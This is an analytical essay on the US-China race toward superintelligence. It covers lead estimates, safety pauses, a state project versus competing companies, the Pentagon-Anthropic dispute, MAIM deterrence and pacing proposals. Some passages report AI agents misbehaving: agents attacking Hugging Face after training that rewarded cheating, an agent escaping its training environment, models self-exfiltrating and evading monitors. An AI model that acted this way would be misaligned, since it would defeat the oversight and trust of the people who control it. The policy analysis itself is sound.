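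### What shrinks it

Theft is the fastest way to lose a lead. A rival with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Stolen methods take longer to help but remain useful for longer, because the rival can skip the failed experiments behind them and apply them to every later model. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies have penetrated all the leading American labs, the lead may already be close to zero. The gap between released American and Chinese models is some evidence against this, since Chinese companies would profit from selling a better model if they had one. But a government that had stolen the best weights might well keep them for its own use.

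Distillation, which doesn't require spying, means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training another model to imitate the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of service, though it isn't itself illegal. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official thought Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

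Chips reach China legally and illegally. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under some conditions. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved another $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. He also cites research finding that a disruption to the chip supply would hurt China more than the United States, so chip controls probably affect how fast China can advance on its own.

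In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and companies could do something about it.

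Their question can be put in numbers. Suppose the United States stops completely, and China continues at some fraction of its usual speed because it no longer has new American models to learn from. The time until China draws level is the lead divided by that fraction:

| American lead | China at full speed | China at half speed | China at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
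| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

So halving China's speed is worth as much as doubling the lead. But a pause wouldn't slow China immediately. Its companies could keep distilling the American models already on sale, and would slow down only once they had matched them. A lead held in an unreleased and well-guarded model would therefore last longer than the same lead in a public one.

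### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks a long lead would make superintelligence safer. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides rush through an intelligence explosion and abandon all caution. He says the United States could use part of a healthy lead to do extra alignment work at the critical moment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

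Using a lead to pause for safety research makes sense, since a country with no lead can't pause without falling behind. Whether the lead would be long enough depends on how long the missing research takes. Nobody knows, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. With a seven-month lead, the US could pause for a year and stay ahead only if China slowed to less than 58 percent of its normal speed, or less than 29 percent for a two-year pause.

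Research also doesn't finish on schedule. Suppose alignment researchers have an even chance of solving the remaining problems within 12 months, and are equally likely to succeed in each month that they keep trying. They would have a 33 percent chance of finishing within seven months and a 55 percent chance within 14. If they fail, the government has used up its lead and still has to decide whether to go ahead.

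The pause may also have to cover more than one model. If there are five more generations before superintelligence and each needs its own safety work, a seven-month lead allows about six weeks for each. That is enough time to audit for known failures and fix the ones found, but very little time to discover a new kind of failure.

Aschenbrenner could answer that AI systems would be doing most of the research by then. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they would do nearly six years of work in seven months. This is the best argument for saving the lead until the end. But it works only if people can trust the research, and current agents are least trustworthy on long tasks that nobody can easily check. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, however fast the researcher thinks.

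Racing for a lead also brings superintelligence sooner, which leaves less time for safety research before it arrives. Suppose that without a race, superintelligence would arrive in five years and the United States would be six months ahead. With a race, it would arrive in three years and the lead would be a year. If the government used its whole lead for safety research, researchers would have five and a half years without the race and four with it. The race would add six months at the end but take away 24 months at the start, so each month gained would have to be at least as useful as four months lost. That is possible, because researchers learn more from a system close to the dangerous one, but supporters of racing have to argue for it.

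A government can avoid this trade by slowing its rival instead of speeding itself up. Stopping theft, distillation and smuggling would lengthen the lead without bringing superintelligence closer. Ordinary safety rules need not shorten the lead much. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that their effect on the race is too small to be sure which country they favour. For example, a rule that made companies guard their model weights might slow them a little and still help the United States. But his argument doesn't apply to a pause of a year or more, which could use up the entire lead.

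Rendall and colleagues object more broadly that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

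### Would the leader stop?

Stopping is worthwhile if the safety gained outweighs the risk of being overtaken. Suppose the government's system has a probability p of escaping control, and another month of work would lower this by an amount g. Let H be the harm if China gets there first, on a scale where a loss of control counts as 1. Waiting a month is then the better choice only if the chance that China overtakes during that month is below

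g ÷ (H − p + g)

Suppose a system has a 20 percent risk of loss of control, and another month of work would cut that to 19 percent. A government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control has an H of 1, and should wait only if the chance of being overtaken that month is below 1.2 percent. Another government might think that China had a 30 percent chance of losing control, and that Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as a loss of control if China kept control. Its H would be 0.37, and it could accept up to a 5.6 percent chance of being overtaken.

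If both governments know that China is exactly seven months behind, the United States can wait six months without being overtaken, which lowers the risk from its own system from 20 to 14 percent.

Now suppose the two governments don't know the lead and think it equally likely to be any whole number of months from one to 12. The average is six and a half months, almost the same as before. But a single month's delay now has a one-in-12 chance, or 8.3 percent, of letting China catch up. That is over the limit for both governments, so neither should wait at all. To justify waiting, a month's work would have to cut the risk by more than about 1.5 percentage points for the less frightened government and by more than 7.3 points for the more frightened one.

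So a lead that nobody can measure may add no safety, however long it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, such knowledge made the race more dangerous because of how the runner-up might react. This example leaves out that reaction. If China sped up when it learned of an American pause, the safe wait would be shorter than six months.

Real leaders might be less willing to stop than the formula suggests. No team in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 43 games delayed its final system over imminent safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a president who believes that will set H high. He would also have to trust his scientists that another month was making the system safer, while his intelligence agencies warned that China might be closer than it looked.

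The uncertainty would probably get worse as the stakes rose. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Americans currently know a good deal about Chinese AI because Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to test. If an American project frightened Beijing into keeping those models secret, the United States would know much less about its lead just when it needed to decide whether that lead was large enough to let it stop.

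## Would a state project be safer than competing companies?

A state project could probably guard its model weights better than companies can, and one order would be enough to stop it. But it wouldn't necessarily be better at controlling its AI. It would also work largely in secret and leave a few officials in charge of an extremely powerful technology. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought tentatively judged that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but thought nobody should be confident either way.

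### Guarding the weights

The best reason to involve the state is to protect model weights from theft. In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and level 3 crime syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of a leading foreign intelligence service, and level 5 its top-priority ones. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), attackers in those top-priority operations may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack.

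A rich company could plausibly reach security level 4 if it spent heavily. Level 5 probably requires a government, because a company can't tap a foreign spy agency's communications to learn its plans, or check job applicants against intelligence files. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach level 5.

Such defences would help with control too. If spies can't get the weights out of a data centre, it will also be hard for a misbehaving model to copy itself out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a misaligned AI as a form of insider threat. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

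However, the government could provide this security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is 34 percent. If government help cut each company's risk to 3 percent, that chance would fall to 11 percent. With the same help, a merged project's risk would be lower still, at 3 percent, but it would lose this advantage if it drew attacks nearly four times as likely to succeed.

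Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, since a rival would know which project to target. A big project would also have more people and buildings to protect than any one company has now. Model weights are easier to guard than research know-how. A later RAND report points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can lock it in one place. If four companies pooled their methods, one well-placed spy could learn all of them. Managers could prevent this by keeping the teams apart, but they would then lose much of the benefit of pooling.

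### Ending the race at home

Competing companies have reason to neglect safety if it slows them down. Merging them into one project would remove most of that pressure, though teams inside the project might still compete. But a merger would also remove some pressures that encourage safety. Forethought notes that rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by being more reliable. Anthropic, for example, used models from six developers in the simulations of misbehaving agents it published in 2026.

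The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that merging teams might reduce the risk of disaster only slightly. With five teams, moderate enmity (0.5) and nobody knowing how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If four of the teams are American and they merge, the race that remains is between an American project and a Chinese one, which presumably fear each other more than OpenAI fears Anthropic. If enmity rises to 1 as a result, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If everybody knows how capable every team is, the same merger and rise in enmity leave the chance unchanged at 67 percent.

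Pooling the companies' chips might also speed up the project and lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause. The drawbacks Forethought lists are bureaucracy, less innovation and the likelihood that China would centralise its own projects in response. Barnett and Scher think a declared project would alarm other countries and could bring China into the race the project was meant to win.

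A single state project should be easier to stop than several companies, at least in practice. Its director can order an end to a training run, while the companies would have to agree among themselves or wait for a law. Barnett and Scher count this as an advantage, and add that if the project's leaders found their plan too dangerous, they could switch to designing technology to enforce a wider halt.

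It is less clear whether the leaders of a state project would want to pause. A company that pauses loses money, but the head of a project set up to beat China would have to tell the president that the country was giving up its advantage.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control as high for both a national project and lightly regulated companies. They think a project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They favour an international halt, so they have no stake in making either arrangement look good. A single rating of "high" could hide a big difference between the two, but Barnett and Scher, who take loss of control as seriously as anyone, do not think that putting the state in charge would fix it.

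### What the Manhattan Project did

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far from building a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States first tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

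Historians usually name Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He left at the end of 1944. Rotblat recalled four decades later that security officers had suspected him of spying, and that he had agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. So his departure gave them no reason to reconsider. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. The petition went up through the project's chain of command, and President Truman apparently never saw it.

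The Manhattan Project's secrecy limited oversight at home but did not keep out Soviet spies. In 1943, Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. He learned about the bomb only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from inside Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design.

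The war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project's scientists a reason to carry on, and they weren't ignoring evidence that the project might kill everyone, since they had satisfied themselves that a test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But the case shows that a large state project can outlive the reason for starting it, and that excellent physicists mostly went along. A superintelligence project could also outlive its original reason if China turned out to be far behind.

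Today's AI researchers can resign, join a competitor and explain why in public, and several have. In a classified project with no domestic competitor, they would have much less freedom to do this, so the legal protection for dissenters that Harris and Harris recommend would matter more there than in any company.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Such analogies are common. In February 2025, for example, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons points out that AI does much of its harm when people misuse a model that a company has released, and that nuclear weapons have no real equivalent of such a release. She wants to give the government space and time to deal with these threats.

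A secret project might release nothing, which would avoid the problem she describes. But the analogy fails there too, because a finished bomb stays in storage until somebody orders its use, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Would Apollo be a better model?

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo partly because they worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its association with bombs and fears about radiation held it back for decades. They expect a secret military AGI programme to make people suspicious of AI in the same way. They also doubt that the United States would beat China in a contest of giant construction projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

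Apollo was also a race against a rival, with a deadline, so it is a fair test of whether an open state project can stop. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts. Congress held public hearings into the fire. NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, but still reached the Moon in 1969.

That record is more encouraging than Los Alamos's. But NASA stopped only after people had died, and its engineers could take the burnt capsule apart to find the faults. A project that loses control of a superintelligence may get no such warning beforehand and have no chance to investigate afterward.

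Openness also has a drawback, because anything the project publishes will reach Beijing. Chessen and Martell accept this because they think attempts to keep AGI knowledge secret would fail anyway. A project could limit what Beijing learns by publishing accident reports and safety research while keeping its weights and training methods secret. Outsiders could then check its claims about control, though some safety findings would be hard to explain without describing the model.

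### A few people in charge

If the project succeeded, whoever gave the system its orders would have enormous power. Harris and Harris warn that an official appointed for four years might end up more powerful than any leader in history. Solving control wouldn't remove this danger, because an obedient system would also follow a usurper's orders.

Forethought says having several projects helps because rivals have the skill to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. They might discover, for example, that a developer had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to one person. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, so people outside a company have AI nearly as good as its own. A single project could keep its best models to itself, and its leaders could reverse any rules requiring it to share them. Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project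 from ignoring such rules.

Harris and Harris want the checks in place before anyone needs them, and they look to the nuclear chain of command for ideas:

- Operators could make narrowly defined decisions quickly, while bigger ones would go to somebody more accountable to voters.
- Codes and keys could confirm that an instruction to the most dangerous models was genuine.
- The project would test its officials for signs of duress or foreign influence.
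- Overseers would talk directly and constantly to the researchers, so that managers couldn't filter what they heard.
- The project would be able to halt after a serious security breach, or if the oversight itself was at serious risk of failing.

Direct access to researchers is probably the most useful of these for control. Dozens of people in government and the labs told Harris and Harris that company policy teams stand between officials and the engineers who know what is going wrong.

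The nuclear model has a serious gap, though, because an American president has sole authority to order a launch, as Gibbons notes. This is the kind of unchecked power that Harris and Harris want to prevent. The codes confirm that the order comes from the president but provide no check on whether it is a good idea. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision, which would be a better starting point. Harris and Harris also acknowledge that an AI is much harder to constrain than a missile, because a launch officer chooses among a few actions, while a user can ask an AI for almost anything.

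Companies have accountability problems too. Gibbons compares the president's position to that of executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who decide whether to release systems that could eventually harm millions. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. The main protection at present is that there are several such executives, and none of them controls a military.

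### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 is more recent evidence of how a state project might treat safety limits. In January it adopted an AI strategy built around speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (ExecutiveGov). According to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*, the strategy includes testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" (Defense One, 2026), so suppliers can't forbid legal uses.

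Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks, with two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date, because the government can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built the limits into Claude's safeguards as well as the company's contracts.

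Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and it refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Amodei said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove the safeguards. He found it contradictory to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

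The Pentagon worried that a model with its supplier's limits built in might fail in the middle of an operation. In September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this concern by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to companies.

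A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case under a different law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case it had lost, and in late November Morse thought the court would probably agree to (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

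The two sides disagreed about how the military may use a model, not about whether anyone could lose control of it. A commander whose system refuses a lawful order could fairly say that control has already failed. But a department that treats a supplier's limits as a threat to operations might see a control lead's veto the same way, especially late in a race. Its strategy already lets officials waive the testing that such a veto would depend on.

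Competition gave only partial protection. Anthropic could refuse, explain why in public and sue the government. But OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic, so the military still had a supplier. In a single state project, no separate company could refuse or sue, and a researcher who objected would have to do so within the chain of command.

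At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If so, the Pentagon can't judge for itself whether a superintelligence is under control. This is a reason to bring researchers who understand the models into government. A state project would do that, but the government could also hire them as inspectors without asking them to build anything.

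### Arrangements in between

Forethought thinks that doing either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen, and it suggests some mixed designs. In one, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly weaker than its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep the most dangerous step in one well-guarded place and spread the benefits, but the project would still hold the strongest model.

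Alternatively, several companies could keep building, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. This looks better for control, because the developers would not be the ones deciding whether to stop. The companies could get level 5 security from the state and still have rivals able to spot their mistakes. The approving body would need enough expertise to challenge the developers, access to their staff and test results, and legal protection from dismissal by a president who wanted to win the race. Without that independence, it could start approving models without proper scrutiny if it were warned that China was close.

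## What could the United States do instead of racing?

The United States could threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, pay to keep its options open, slow its own companies down, or agree on limits with China. It could also combine these options. Each has a serious weakness, and the plans that would most reduce the risk of losing control depend on inspection equipment that nobody has finished building. Even so, a national project has to be better than these alternatives, as well as better than doing nothing while China builds superintelligence alone.

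An alternative to racing can be the better choice even if it only partly works. In one of the earlier examples, China had a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence if the United States held back, which could justify an American project with up to an 18.5 percent risk of losing control. A project with a 10 percent risk would be within that limit. But if an agreement let inspectors stop four out of five Chinese attempts, China's chance would fall to 10 percent and the limit to 3.7 percent, so the same project would be too risky. Any alternative that cut China's chance below 27 percent would be better than this project, provided it did no great harm of its own.

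### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival finish a superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to other states. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that understood this would have little reason to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists without any treaty.

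An attacker would probably begin with spying. It could then try covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders damage the weights or the training data so that the model turns out worse than expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

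The drawback for the United States is that it would have to leave its own data centres open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They similarly want the United States and China to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to make clear how they would escalate. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show that a site was only running a chatbot.

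Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to prevent a national superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could easily use satellites to spot a desert compound full of researchers, and that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation. They also think an all-out intelligence explosion under today's safeguards would make losing control "highly likely and the default".

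For MAIM to work, a state has to see what its rival is doing. That is harder than watching missile silos, because developers can increasingly train one model across many data centres, and satellites can't photograph a new algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies need only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch most companies. That may work against companies, but a state project would aim for level 5 security, which is supposed to stop the best foreign spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. The best argument for putting the state in charge is that it can guard the weights, but security that strong would also remove the least violent ways of stopping a project.

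Sabotage would also delay a rival's project more than prevent it, because the rival would keep its researchers, its know-how, and probably backup copies. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes secret sabotage easier to hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a bug doesn't know that anyone has warned it, so it isn't deterred. A nervous government might also blame its rival for a real bug.

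The worst danger is a war. To see when a government might prefer to attack, let h be the chance that the rival's project would succeed if left alone, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and H the harm if it went ahead. Let w be the chance that the attack causes a war, and W the harm from that war. Attacking is the lesser evil only if

h × s × H > w × W

Suppose h is 0.4, s is 0.5, and a war would be half as bad as losing control of superintelligence. A government that puts H at 0.37 should attack only if the chance of war is below about 15 percent. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as a loss of control, so that H is 1, would attack if the chance of war were anything up to 40 percent. Fear of losing the race therefore makes both racing and preventive attack more likely.

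Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction, with a "relentless danger of preemptive action". Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, based on its spies' estimates of what an AI system will soon be able to do. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that one side misread the other badly enough to attack, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 40 percent. Mazarr prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

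In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), his RAND colleagues David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In nuclear strategy, commanders whose forces can ride out an attack and still respond don't have to launch at the first alarm. Similarly, a country that expects to survive a rival's getting AGI first has less reason to race or attack. Under their plan, American companies could also carry on with their work.

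The plan is attractive if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a more advanced enemy. But nobody knows what resilience against a superintelligence would require. The plan also doesn't slow development, so the companies would be about as likely to lose control of their AI as they would be without it, although stronger networks might limit the damage.

### Keeping options open

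RAND also published a broader strategy in 2026, called Freedom of Action, which starts from how little anyone knows. Clark (2026) sums it up in *Import AI 473* as spending money now to preserve choices for later. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic but writes the newsletter separately from the company.

RAND proposes that the United States invest in four areas. The first is the relationship between people and AI, which includes safety research, tools that keep people in charge, and preparing society for disruption. The second is security, where the government would learn to track frontier systems and computing power at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying agreements, and train regulators. The third is an overhaul of the national security agencies for the AI era, and the fourth is better information and emergency plans for citizens, firms and governments.

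The right strategy depends on five questions that nobody can answer yet:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development grows |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain it, suppress it or find other protection |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Only coercion can bring restraint |
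| Can one state gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense, if the United States can keep the lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can a state suppress rival projects? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while one side holds back |

A national superintelligence project depends on two assumptions, that a decisive lead is possible and that people could live safely with the result. If either is wrong, the project could leave the country worse off than before. RAND lists American dominance as only one of seven strategies. The others include joint development with China, a verified global moratorium and, as a last resort, remote settlements that could survive without the rest of civilisation.

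A weakness of Freedom of Action is that its options expire. If nobody starts building inspection equipment in 2026, the United States can't use it in 2028, and a seven-month lead could disappear while officials gather information. Companies would meanwhile keep training more capable models. Without a deadline or an agreed warning sign, the strategy could easily turn into racing. Clark thinks the country already follows an acceleration strategy, like somebody who spends everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. His own company builds some of the most capable models, but he is right that safety measures should be in place before they are needed.

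### Slowing American companies

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes pacing AI development, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve, without halting progress, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models fail in ways worth studying, and he wants time to study those failures.

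His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors who work inside them. The evaluators could then check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

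Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei writes in his sequel that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. He proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a pause, which he thinks is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large and safe development is possible.

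OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further in principle on 30 November by calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to build smarter AI, but say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI also reports that it suspended work on its strongest models in September, at "a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from a training environment.

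That is some evidence that a company will stop when it is frightened enough. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so there is not yet an agreement that a company could break.

They do suggest a measuring stick, called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed eight days earlier. Before developers teach a model to solve problems or behave well, they train it to predict enormous amounts of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain it remains. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage, then

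loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of AI's progress comes from better prediction, as measured by perplexity, so developers could use perplexity to set shared limits. They would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

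Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks loss is an excellent research tool and can predict how strong a model will be after this stage of training, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most obvious problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding. In Kaplan's figures, reported in iFeng's *Anthropic Responds to the AI Speed-Limit Idea* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

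Companies could also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that somebody could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter. The logarithm of a number near zero is very negative, so a few such words could ruin the model's score on ordinary text even though it kept most of its abilities.

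Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover, and he thinks this could make misalignment worse. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI likewise traced the attack on Hugging Face partly to training that had rewarded cheating. A badly chosen limit could therefore push developers towards the kind of training that has caused the most trouble.

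Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to express as a single number. Larsen and colleagues judge that even a simple ban of a few months on lower perplexity would be good, though worse than other pacing proposals. That seems fair for a short ban, since companies would need time to find ways around it.

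### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

The usual charge against all of these plans is that they would help China catch up. The answer depends on how fast each country would move. Let L be the American lead in months of progress, and let u and c be the speeds of American and Chinese development, where 1 is the normal speed. After T months, the lead is

L − (c − u) × T

Suppose the lead is seven months, and American companies work at half speed for a year. At the end of that year, their models are as capable as they would otherwise have been after six months, so safety researchers gain half a year. If China continues at full speed, the American lead shrinks to one month, and the charge is largely right. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has fewer new American models to learn from, the lead shrinks to four months. If both countries work at half speed, the lead stays at seven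 months.

Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would give developers time without giving up the American lead, and his sequel combines safety cooperation with China and continued export controls on chips. Export controls, better security and limits on distillation would all reduce c, but nobody has measured by how much, and his reply works only if the reduction is large enough. Amodei, Altman and Brockman also have a commercial interest in pacing, because limiting every developer's speed benefits the companies already ahead.

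Another reply is that a lead isn't worth much if whoever holds it never uses it for safety. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues don't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to make its AI safer. If they are right, a slowdown would give up a small lead that the United States wouldn't have used for safety anyway. A government more worried about Chinese dominance than about losing control of AI won't find this argument very persuasive.

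### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have started talking about AI safety, but they haven't agreed to slow down. When Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed this "incident reporting hotline" and the encouragement of further cooperation. When Trump and Xi met in November, they discussed "minimum guardrails". Neither meeting produced a treaty that limits training runs or lets inspectors into data centres, and Trump has rejected global rules for AI.

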